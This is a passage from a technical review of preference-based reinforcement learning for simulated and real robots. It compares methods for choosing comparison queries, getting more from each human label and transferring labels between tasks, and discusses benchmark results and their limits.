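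The remedy has three parts. First, the algorithm asks only about recent runs, usually the last ten. It picks pairs from these at random, so it needs only one reward model. Second, the agent takes half of its training experience from the same runs, where the reward model should be most accurate. Third, the algorithm cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the original pair's label.

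On a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, the average returns over five runs were:

| Scripted labels | PEBBLE, choosing by disagreement | Hu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 205 | 672 |
| 100 | 389 | 803 |
| 150 | 571 | 862 |

An agent trained on the hand-written reward scored 949. The new method did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. These gains come from all three parts of the method combined, but Hu and colleagues also tested changing only the choice of clips on three walking and running tasks, and this helped considerably. The evidence from robot arms is much weaker. With 2,000 labels, the new method unlocked a door in 80% of trials and PEBBLE in 74%, but the standard deviations were about 38 percentage points.

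Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history instead of asking only about its recent behaviour. They point out, correctly, that good clips turn up in that history only by chance. But the history mostly contains behaviour worse than what the agent does now, so the test doesn't rule out that an agent asked only about recent behaviour would benefit from questions about good behaviour it has never tried.

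Misalignment also can't explain the 2017 ablations, because Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train only on fresh experience, and Hu and colleagues note that such methods don't have this problem. Choosing questions by disagreement must therefore have another weakness. Perhaps reward models can disagree about many things that don't affect the best policy.

### Ten questions about a fixed set of recordings

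Asking about recent behaviour is no help offline, where the recordings never change. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose offline questions by how much the answer could change the best policy. They train several reward models and then, for each one, a *value function*, which estimates the return an agent can still collect from a given point onwards. If $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of these value functions, the algorithm looks for the pair of recordings $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with the largest

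$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|$$

Suppose one value function gives the two recordings 10 and 4, and the other gives them 5 and 9. The score is $|5-(-5)|=10$, and whichever recording the person prefers, the answer counts against one of the value functions. If the second function gives 5 and −1 instead, the score is 0. The functions still assign different values to each recording, but both put the first one ahead by 6, so the answer would not help to choose between them.

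OPRIDE also tries to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. It lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most. A discount factor of 0.7, for example, takes 30% off the estimated value of what comes next, so the policy relies less on uncertain estimates of future reward. This is cautious only if rewards are positive, as Yang and colleagues assume. If rewards were negative, it would make uncertain steps look better, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether rewards are positive or negative.

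Yang and colleagues allowed ten questions per task. On ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the method OPRIDE scored 65.3 on average, and the best of four other methods scored 57.0. In six mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, OPRIDE scored 56.8 and the best of the others scored 52.8.

The OPRIDE ablation gives a better idea of how much the choice of questions matters. On seven Meta-World tasks, with the same adjustment to the discount factor throughout, OPRIDE's own rule averaged 83.5, while disagreement, at 56.8, again did no better than random questions, at 58.1. More than half of OPRIDE's lead came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the other two rules mostly failed.

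Ten answers are so few that the recordings alone might account for much of a method's score. Like Shin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues tested this by setting the reward to zero everywhere. On a task called "push", the all-zero reward scored 57.5 and OPRIDE 59.1. The other four methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7, so their ten answers apparently made the results worse than having no reward. On "sweep", OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the all-zero reward 29.0, so the answers clearly mattered there.

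OPRIDE updates its reward models and value functions after every answer. A person might need less than a minute to give ten answers, but would have to wait for the computer between answers.

### Looking for something better to ask about

An online agent can also go out and find behaviour worth asking about. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, present a method in which uncertainty affects both what the agent does and which clips people see. It starts without recordings or pretrained models. As it goes along, it learns a reward model, a value function and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state. It trains several versions of each and uses the differences between their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. While there are still questions left in the budget, the agent plans every step:

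1. It uses the dynamics model to simulate 512 possible sequences of actions, looking 7 or 11 steps ahead.
2. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus the value of the final state, with a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three kinds of model.
3. It refines the best sequences a few times, carries out the first action of the result, and starts planning again.

When the questions run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

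The test used ten Meta-World tasks and allowed from 500 scripted labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering. The full system's average success rate was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% without the bonuses and the special choice of pairs, and 60.8% and 61.6% for two older methods. These figures are averages over the whole of training, so they depend on how quickly a system learns as well as how skilled it becomes. In two extra tasks, the agent saw only camera images. An older method did better on one of them, making a two-legged "cheetah" run.

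Most of the improvement seems to come from exploring the environment and from the choice of pairs. Average success was 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain dynamics and 69.3% without the special choice of pairs. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward made little difference, with average success at 75.5%.

The paper's pseudocode has an odd rule for choosing pairs. It scores each pair by adding the average predicted chance that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. The pairs in the earlier table score 0.52 for the twitching, 0.84 for the graze and 0.99 for the full press. The rule would therefore pick the full press, whose answer all the models already predict. Measured in bits, that is nearly the worst choice available. Yet Nabail and colleagues report that their rule beat both disagreement and the 50% rule on difficult tasks. With the 50% rule, average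 success at opening a door was 0.1%. Perhaps their rule works because a pair with a clear winner usually contains at least one good clip, which random pairs tend to lack.

Giving 10,000 labels would take a person about 11 hours at 4 seconds per answer, whereas OPRIDE used ten labels per task. This thousandfold difference doesn't reflect efficiency alone, because OPRIDE starts with recordings that already include some competent behaviour, while UBP2's agent has to discover everything for itself.

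### Asking about what a person taught badly

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations and uses comparisons to fill the gaps. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee might avoid the laptop but forget to keep away from the person at the table. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the laptop, and the algorithm first sorts these features into three groups. If the person handled a feature consistently in the demonstrations, the algorithm keeps the weight it inferred from them. If the person neglected a feature, it discards that weight and treats every value as equally plausible. If a language model labels a feature irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, the algorithm assumes a weight near zero.

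The method then asks about the pair of options expected to reveal the most about the weights. The two options usually differ in the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty concerns those. Standard active learning treats all the demonstrations as accurate, so it has to use its first few questions to correct the errors it learned from them.

In simulation, the new method outperformed standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 settings. This is a useful gain when each question takes a few seconds. The largest gap in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions on a task with a stove and two neglected features.

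Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions about each of two tasks under four conditions. In two of the conditions, the robot told people which feature it was unsure about and asked them to concentrate on it. These explanations and the targeted questions each brought the learned reward significantly closer to the true one, and they worked best together. People also reported a lower workload when given explanations. This is unusually direct evidence about effort, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants the robot's goals and gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer.

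The explanations may also cause problems later on. In simulations with one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the learned reward got worse after more questions. If people judge only the distance to the person at the table, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was likewise unsure how much priority to give the feature over the others.

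### Answers that say more than "this one"

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, however well an algorithm chooses the question, so several methods ask people for more. The 2022 thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* covers sliders that let people show how much better one clip is, and grades for each clip in addition to the comparison. A slider with five positions could provide up to 2.3 bits, but only if people use it consistently, and comparisons were meant to avoid relying on that consistency.

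People can also give a reason for their choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the reward model may learn to favour red. A reason such as "because the box is larger" identifies size as the feature that matters.

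Their method uses a language model to turn the reason into a list of numbers, which it treats as a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It splits each clip's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training pushes the first part to account for the person's choice and the remainder to contribute equally to both clips' rewards.

One experiment tested the effect of attaching reasons to comparisons, using simulated cubes and 1,000 comparisons for each of two tasks. After the cubes' colours were swapped, a reward model trained without reasons predicted the right choice in the picking task 60% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained with reasons. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%. When the models used camera images instead of exact positions, the model trained without reasons relied so heavily on colour that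 its accuracy was only 17%, compared with 71% for the model trained with reasons.

The number of comparisons was the same with and without reasons, but giving reasons would have taken more effort. If a choice takes 4 seconds and a reason another 10, choosing between 1,000 pairs takes 67 minutes, and giving reasons for a quarter of them adds 42 minutes. In that time, the person could have compared another 625 pairs.

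Asking for reasons would still have been a better use of time here, because models trained without them improved very little with more comparisons. But this is about the best possible case for reasons, since colour and size went together in every training pair. Comparing a small red cube with a large blue one would also show whether colour or size matters, if someone thought to include that pair. A program supplied the reasons, and for the cubes they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or expensive to collect.

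Other researchers have tried to make reasons easier to give or use. In *PREDILECT* (2024), people write a comment in their own words, and a language model identifies which parts of the clip the comment refers to. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tick one or more reasons on a fixed list. Ticking a box is presumably faster than writing, but people can't give a reason that isn't on the list.

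*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaces comparisons with labels to teach an agent many skills at once. A person watches one clip and names the behaviour, such as running or a backflip, or marks it as irrelevant. If there are ten equally common kinds of behaviour, the chance that at least one of two random clips shows running is 19%, and with 20 kinds it is about 10%. Asking which clip shows better running is therefore usually wasted, whereas a name is informative whatever the clip shows. So far, the experiments have used only simulated labellers. A name also gives no information about which of two runs is better, so the method suits an agent that needs many skills more than one that has to master a single task.

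The strongest results with real people come from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Annotators watch two complete runs, choose their own criteria, such as speed or care, and pick a winner for each. This avoids some awkward choices. For example, when a robot serves toast, one run might use the spatula but drop the toast, while the other picks it up with the gripper, which is unhygienic. An annotator giving an overall preference would have to decide which fault is worse, and the label would not record why.

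The reward model takes the name of a criterion as input and gives each criterion a separate score. The policy takes all the scores as inputs and learns which behaviour goes with which scores, so it can then produce behaviour that matches high scores on every criterion. On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, this approach did 38 percentage points better than the next best method, with 20 trials per method.

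Some of the advantage comes from having more labels. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs but gave about 1,477 labels, or five per pair. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right containers, the robot succeeded 84% of the time with separate criteria and 73% with overall preferences on the same number of pairs. With as many overall labels as separate-criteria labels, the success rate for overall preferences rose to 79%, and the remaining gap is within the margin of error. On a second simulated task, separate criteria still did much better, because the robot had to combine speed and placement in a way that no recording showed.

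How the policy uses the scores also matters. Torne and colleagues also averaged the scores from the same detailed labels into one number and trained a policy with a different method. On the container task, that policy succeeded 18% of the time, far less often than the one trained on overall preferences.

Torne and colleagues report that each label took about 50% less time than an overall preference, since the annotator watches the videos only once for several labels. With five labels per pair, each pair would take about two and a half times as long. Comparing methods by the number of pairs would leave out this extra time, and comparing them by the number of labels would overstate it. The extra time may well be worthwhile on a real robot, because every new pair requires two more full runs.

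## Benchmark experiments on learning more from each label

A training run may last a million steps, and 100 comparisons between 50-step clips cover at most 10,000 of them. At least 99% of the agent's behaviour is then unlabelled, but it still contains information about how the environment works. Several methods supplement people's answers with this unlabelled behaviour or with assumptions about the task. Most of them build on PEBBLE, and most of the evidence comes from scripted teachers that never make mistakes.

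### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made two main changes to the training loop from 2017. One concerns what happens before the first question. So that the first clips show more than random twitching, PEBBLE starts with about 10,000 steps of exploration, in which the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

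Here $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among all those stored so far. If that neighbour is 10 centimetres away instead of 1, the reward is higher by $\log 10\approx 2.3$. As the agent keeps returning to a place, neighbours accumulate there and the reward falls, so the agent gets more reward by moving elsewhere. In the button task, before anyone sees a clip, the arm might have reached up, swung sideways and knocked the button, which gives people real differences to judge.

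PEBBLE's other change is to the learning algorithm. The 2017 algorithms learned from each batch of experience and discarded it, whereas PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores experience and learns from it many times. PEBBLE recomputes all the stored rewards after each batch of answers (every 20,000 steps in the walking tasks) so that they match the current reward model. For example, the reward model might give 0.5 for each step of hovering at first, and −0.2 after some new answers. Without recomputing the rewards, the agent would keep learning from thousands of old steps that hovering is good.

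Relabelling saves labels indirectly, because the agent responds to each batch of answers sooner and the next clips show better behaviour. It doesn't add any information about what people want.

Lee and colleagues tested this with scripted labels and ten runs per task. Three of the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that have to walk, run or balance. With 1,400 labels per task, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the hand-written reward. Even with up to 2,100 labels, a reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the hand-written reward. On a four-legged walking task, relabelling and exploration both helped. Exploration also improved the 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

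PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, but with far more labels. It used 2,500 to 10,000 for simpler tasks such as closing a drawer, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole. At 4 seconds per answer, 50,000 labels would take a person about 56 hours.

The researchers also answered questions themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers, the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's reward got the maximum score while walking on one of its two legs, whereas an agent trained with 200 human answers walked on both. These are good demonstrations that the method can teach things the benchmark's reward leaves out. But like the 2017 backflip, they can be judged only from video, so they don't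 show that 50 answers are enough for the tasks with measured scores.

### Letting the reward model label more clips

SURF (2022) gets extra training data from clips that nobody has labelled. The reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer in each unlabelled pair. When it is confident enough, the system trains on that prediction, called a *pseudo-label*, as if a person had given it. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), who describe the method in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set the confidence threshold at 0.99 and used four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones in each batch.

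Under the Bradley–Terry model, 99% confidence requires the clips' summed rewards to differ by at least 4.6. The slope of the loss at that point is only 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the expected answer in the first section's worked example. Each pseudo-label therefore changes the reward model very little, so any benefit has to come from using many of them.

SURF also cuts shorter pieces out of each labelled clip and keeps the original label, much as Hu and colleagues later did. With 60-step clips and pieces of 45 to 55 steps, there are 121 ways to cut each clip. This makes the reward model less likely to rely on exactly where a clip starts or ends. But a cut can remove up to 15 steps, so if the arm touches the button only in the last five steps, some pieces will leave out the touch and their label will no longer make sense.

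Other researchers who ran SURF got mixed results. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on a scale where 1 is the performance of SAC with the true reward. With 50 scripted labels on a two-legged walking task, SURF scored 0.47 and PEBBLE 0.21. With 500 labels on a cheetah running task, SURF scored 0.56 and PEBBLE 0.86. Muslimani and Taylor found SURF ahead of PEBBLE on five of nine tasks and behind on four, with wide error margins. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over six tasks of 0.43 for SURF and 0.53 for PEBBLE. These teams were all testing methods of their own and had less reason to tune SURF carefully, but its gains evidently depend on the task and the settings.

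### Learning what actions lead to

Unlabelled behaviour can also help without anyone guessing which clip is better. Each recorded step shows that a particular action in a particular state led to a particular next state. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this in a method called REED, which splits the reward model into two parts. An *encoder* turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that list into a reward. Training alternates between two jobs:

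1. Using every step the agent has taken so far, the encoder learns to produce numbers from which a simple network can predict the encoding of the next state.
2. Using only the labelled pairs, the encoder and the linear layer learn to predict people's choices.

Suppose two different movements both bring the gripper to the button. The first task gives them similar encodings because they lead to similar states, so a person's answer about one also affects the reward for the other. An ordinary reward model would have to learn about each movement separately.

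There is a trivial way to succeed at the first job, which is to give every state the same encoding. One version of REED did collapse on the robot-arm tasks. The other version has to pick out the true next state from a set of alternatives, which is impossible if all the encodings are the same. Its scores with scripted labels, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED |
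|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

These are averages over all of training, so they reflect how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end. The gains are largest with the fewest labels. On the sweeping task, SURF did about as well as REED.

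Metcalf and colleagues overstate REED's advantage when they conclude that it needs a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE. On the walking task, REED with 50 labels scored below PEBBLE with 500. REED overtook PEBBLE with 100 labels, a fifth as many, when it scored 0.78. On the running task, REED with 100 labels still scored well below PEBBLE with 500.

The table leaves out four-legged walking because the two papers contradict each other. The 2022 paper reports a score of 0.83 for this version of REED with 50 labels. The 2024 paper's table lists 0.31 for it and 0.83 for a competing method, yet the abstract still reports 83% for REED. In the same row, three of the competitors' scores with 500 labels, including the standard deviations, are identical to scores that the 2022 paper gives for other methods. These discrepancies are probably due to a copying error.

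When the researchers replaced the prediction task with one that used altered images, they did not get the same improvement, which suggests that information about the dynamics matters. REED did little for the 2017 method on the two tasks in the top half of the table. With 50 labels, the walking score rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and the running score fell from 0.50 to 0.47.

### Starting from behaviour that is known to be bad

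Most people would agree, without watching a single clip, that random twitching is a poor way to press a button. Muslimani and Taylor turn this into training data with a method called SDP, for sub-optimal data pre-training:

1. Collect 50,000 steps of random behaviour and give each the lowest possible reward, which is zero in these benchmarks.
2. Train the reward model to predict zero for those steps.
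3. Put the same steps in the agent's store of experience, and let the agent act and learn for a short time.
4. Start asking questions, but only about the new behaviour from step 3.

The last step spares people from comparing clips that the reward model already rates as poor. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and tested each combination on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 cases and never significantly reduced either. The original methods also had access to the random behaviour, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gains. Some of the final scores with PEBBLE, averaged over five runs, were:

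| Task | Scripted labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah running | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammering a nail | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

The first four rows are returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and the last two are success rates. The difference in the final running score is not statistically significant, though the agent learned significantly faster.

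Muslimani and Taylor tried two ways of starting the reward model at zero everywhere: setting all the network's weights to zero, and training it to predict zero for random numbers in place of real states. Both did worse than SDP, so the reward model apparently has to learn which states occur in bad behaviour. SDP failed, as one would expect, when they gave zero rewards to recordings of a fully trained agent instead.

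Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people, including four with no background in AI. Twelve gave 48 answers per method to teach the pole task, and seven gave 40 per method for a simpler pendulum task. SDP significantly beat PEBBLE in learning speed or final performance on both tasks. This is some of the best evidence in this area because most methods aren't tested on people other than the researchers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half included such a test.

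Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. With 96 answers in the pole task, that is 38 to 56 seconds of session time per answer, roughly ten times as long as Christiano's contractors took to answer. Most of the extra time presumably went to instructions, practice and waiting for the agent to train. Cutting the labels from 96 to 48 would save little time if people still had to wait.

### Preventing overconfidence from a few answers

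With only 100 labels, a neural network can fit all of them by exaggerating whatever happens to distinguish the preferred clips. The usual loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the preferred clip's predicted reward rises above the other clip's, no matter how large the gap gets.

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, address this by softening the labels. In their method, SEER, the preferred clip gets a label of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the other gets $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. For a single pair, the loss is then lowest when the gap is

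$$\hat R^1-\hat R^2=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the value used for SEER, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, where the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 95%. A larger gap increases the loss. The 2017 assumption that 10% of answers are random has a weaker effect. Under that assumption, widening a large gap lowers the loss very little but never raises it.

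B-Pref found no benefit from softened labels when the scripted teacher made mistakes. Softening may help only when there are very few labels. STAR, the 2025 successor to SEER, worked best with stronger softening on tasks with few labels and weaker softening on tasks with many.

SEER and STAR also correct errors in the agent's value function. An agent estimates an action's value partly from the value of the best action it could take next, so if it overestimates an action it has never tried, it also overestimates the actions leading up to it. Both methods train another value function using only actions in the agent's stored experience, and penalise the policy for straying too far from the actions to which that function gives high values. On the running task, SURF overestimated values by 32%, compared with 7% for STAR.

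Bai and colleagues tested STAR with scripted labels on six tasks, using between 100 and 4,000 labels. Its scores averaged 94% of those of SAC with the true reward, compared with 70% for the best of three older methods and 53% for PEBBLE. They also removed each part of STAR in turn:

| Task | Labels | Full STAR | No softened labels | No policy penalty | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running (return) | 100 | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
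| Opening a window | 100 | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweeping | 4,000 | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

Removing the policy penalty hurt performance more than removing the softened labels on all three tasks. A large part of the improvement in "feedback efficiency" therefore comes from better reinforcement learning, not necessarily from a reward model that learned more from the labels.

STAR's offline results use the human labels collected for *Preference Transformer*. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% improvement over the best existing methods on walking and maze tasks. This figure is hard to reconcile with the averages in their results, which are 75.1 for STAR and 72.3 for the strongest competitor, a difference of 4%. SEER's offline scores are identical to STAR's, so the two papers' offline results count as one piece of evidence.

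### Preparing for a task before anyone describes it

FB-PbRL, the offline method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), does most of its learning before it uses any labels. It first learns to describe each state $s$ by a list of numbers, $B(s)$. Another list of the same length, $z$, represents a task, and the reward for being in a state is approximately the dot product $B(s)\cdot z$. During pre-training, the agent learns from unlabelled recordings how to behave for many randomly chosen values of $z$, each of which defines a different made-up reward.

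When labels arrive, the algorithm only has to find the $z$ that fits them. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the averages of $B(s)$ over the two clips. Leaving out some scaling, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z\cdot(b_1-b_2)}}$$

Suppose each state has only two numbers, with $b_1=(0.8,\,0.1)$ and $b_2=(0.2,\,0.5)$. For the task $z=(1,0)$, the gap is 0.6, so the person prefers the first clip 65% of the time. For $z=(0,1)$, the gap is −0.4, so the person prefers it 40% of the time. Choosing the first clip is therefore evidence for the first task.

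This is the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, as in the theorems, except that pre-training supplies the features. In practice, $z$ has at most a few hundred numbers, far fewer than the weights in a typical reward network. The search also can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The full method then adjusts the features and the policy to suit the chosen task.

The researchers used recordings of aimless exploration, so the agent could not do well just by copying them. With 2,000 scripted labels, FB-PbRL averaged a return of 763 on four tasks with a two-legged robot, while the best of five older methods averaged 254. With a four-legged robot, the averages were 847 and 631. Cutting the labels to 200 on the four-legged tasks reduced performance by only about 10%.

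Most of the improvement seems to come from the pre-training. A variant that kept the pre-trained representations but fitted an ordinary reward model to the labels still averaged 601 with the two-legged robot. But the method depends on what the recordings contain. FB-PbRL scored only 6 on a task where a point had to reach the bottom right corner of a square, because the point rarely went there in the recordings.

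Results with human labels were less impressive. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71% of the time and an older method 70%. On two tasks in which a simulated hand turns a pen, FB-PbRL did better than the best older method on one and slightly worse on the other.

### When a reward model learns from its own guesses

All of these methods let an early reward model, or an assumption, influence behaviour far beyond the examples people have judged. If the reward model is wrong, it can produce evidence that seems to support its mistakes.

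Pseudo-labels are the clearest example of how a reward model's mistakes can be reinforced. Suppose the model wrongly assigns a 99% probability to hovering being better than touching the button. Its pseudo-labels for similar pairs will repeat the mistake, and the system is unlikely to ask a person about those pairs, because the usual selection rule picks pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ. One correct answer from a person may not fix the mistake. If four pseudo-labels on equivalent pairs contradict that answer and all five labels have equal weight, the loss is lowest when the reward model still assigns an 80% probability to the wrong answer.

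A confidence threshold helps if the system keeps rechecking its pseudo-labels, because it can drop them, and the error can disappear, once the person's answer brings confidence below 99%. The error stays if the system keeps the pseudo-labels permanently. Muslimani and Taylor found something similar with SDP, which did worse when the random behaviour kept its initial reward of zero throughout training. Rescoring those steps with the latest reward model meant later answers could correct the zero rewards.

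The agent can also reinforce mistakes. Bai and colleagues describe how an inaccurate reward model distorts the value function, which leads to a worse policy, and call this confirmation bias. That policy also produces the next clips people see, so if it spends all its time hovering, they may have nothing better to choose.

Softened labels limit how confident the reward model becomes, which makes them harder to combine with SURF. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, training pulls predictions on labelled pairs towards 95%, so few unlabelled pairs are likely to pass a 99% confidence threshold.

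REED and FB-PbRL are less exposed to this risk because their extra training data record what happened after each action, which a wrong preference can't change. But similar outcomes are not always equally desirable, and neither method can learn from the dynamics which differences people care about. In Tien's feeding example, knowing exactly how the spoon moves doesn't show that it should stop at the mouth.

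### Whether query budgets have fallen

The most useful comparisons over time are between studies of similar tasks:

| Task | Year and method | Labels | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 2017, Christiano and colleagues | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Nearly matched the hand-written reward |
| Hopper backflip | 2017, Christiano and colleagues | 900 | A researcher | Worked on video |
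| Hopper backflip | 2021, PEBBLE | 50 | A researcher | Worked on video |
| Hopper backflip | 2025, STAR | 50 | A person | Worked on video |
| Cheetah running | 2021, PEBBLE | 1,400 | Program | Matched the hand-written reward |
| Cheetah running | 2025, STAR | 100 | Program | 96% of the best performance |
| Sweeping | 2021, PEBBLE | 25,000 or 50,000 | Program | Matched the hand-written reward |
| Sweeping | 2025, STAR | 4,000 | Program | 81% success |
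| Two-legged walking | 2021, PEBBLE | 1,400 | Program | Matched the hand-written reward |
| Two-legged walking | 2023, Hu and colleagues | 100 | Program | Return of 803, against 949 with the hand-written reward |
| Two-legged walking | 2026, FB-PbRL | 2,000, offline | Program | Return of 962 |

Label budgets for simple simulated movement tasks have almost certainly fallen since 2021, perhaps by a factor of ten. The factor is uncertain because researchers choose round budgets in advance and don't search for the smallest one that works. PEBBLE, for example, might have done nearly as well with fewer than 1,400 labels. Later papers also accept somewhat lower performance.

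The baseline's score varies widely between papers. With 100 scripted labels on the two-legged walking task, PEBBLE scored 389 in Hu and colleagues' experiments and 174 in Muslimani and Taylor's, a larger difference than many of the improvements that papers report. Muslimani and Taylor changed PEBBLE's labelling schedule because its original settings were meant for many more labels, and such choices evidently affect the score a great deal. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

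The decline in labels is less clear for other tasks. The backflip took 900 answers in 2017 and 50 in 2021, but still took 50 in 2025. Robot-arm tasks learned from scratch can still take thousands of labels, and UBP2 used up to 10,000 in 2026. OPRIDE used ten labels and FB-PbRL used 2,000, both for offline learning, but they learned from very different recordings, so comparing their label counts reveals little about a trend.

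These savings also require extra steps of robot movement, which the number of labels doesn't include. PEBBLE's exploration takes 10,000 steps and SDP's random behaviour takes 50,000. At 25 steps per second, the speed of the clips in SDP's user study, a real robot would need about 7 and 33 minutes respectively. This adds little to a million steps of training, which would take 11 hours, but random movements may damage the robot or its surroundings.

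The other methods mainly need more computation. SURF evaluates extra clips, REED trains its encoders on all the stored experience, and STAR trains an additional value function. FB-PbRL needs a large collection of recordings and a long pre-training phase, but the same pre-training can be used for many tasks with the same robot. After pre-training, FB-PbRL overtook the strongest older method on the two-legged tasks with about an hour of further training.

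## Transfer experiments that still need some labels on the new task

Each label budget so far covers a single task. If a robot has learned to open doors from a few thousand comparisons, teaching it to close them takes a few thousand more. Some of the old answers ought to help with the new task, because people tend to prefer smooth, direct movements whatever the robot is doing.

### What carries over to a new task

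A preference label records that one clip is better than another for a particular goal. Suppose the true reward in a door task has two parts:

$$r = g\times(\text{how far the door opens}) + q\times(\text{how smoothly the arm moves})$$

For opening the door, $g=1$ and $q=1$; for closing it, $g=-1$ and $q=1$. A label from the opening task is also correct for closing if the two clips differ only in smoothness, but it is wrong if they differ mainly in how far the door opens. If eight out of ten pairs are of the second kind, copying the labels from opening to closing gives 20% accuracy, which is worse than guessing at random.

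The basic argument for combining many old labels with a few new ones is that a handful of answers on the new task would show whether the old labels need reversing. Even labels that are wrong 80% of the time are useful once reversed.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reuse human preferences from one task on another, although it repeats a common claim in this area, that such preferences "cannot be utilized for the new tasks". One of its baselines copies labels between robot-arm tasks by matching similar clips. Over eight pairs of tasks, this baseline led to an average success rate of 38.1%, compared with 91.7% for scripted labels on the new task. Copying labels this way is clearly a poor substitute for new ones. The comparison doesn't show whether copying beats having no labels, because it leaves out a reward of zero everywhere, which did surprisingly well on one of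 Yang and colleagues' offline tasks.

Hwang and colleagues tested a reward model on a task it had no labels for. They trained it on 6,000 scripted labels from three tasks: pushing an object, pushing it with a wall in the way, and picking it up and placing it with a wall in the way. On picking and placing without a wall, the model predicted the right choice 54.7% of the time. A version trained with a reason for each choice reached 66.3%.

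The first figure probably reflects the difficulty of learning to judge picking and placing at all, more than a failure of transfer. On the most similar old task, picking and placing with a wall, the same model scored only 57.7% even with 2,000 labels, and the version with reasons scored 65.0%. Each model did about as well on the new task as on that one.

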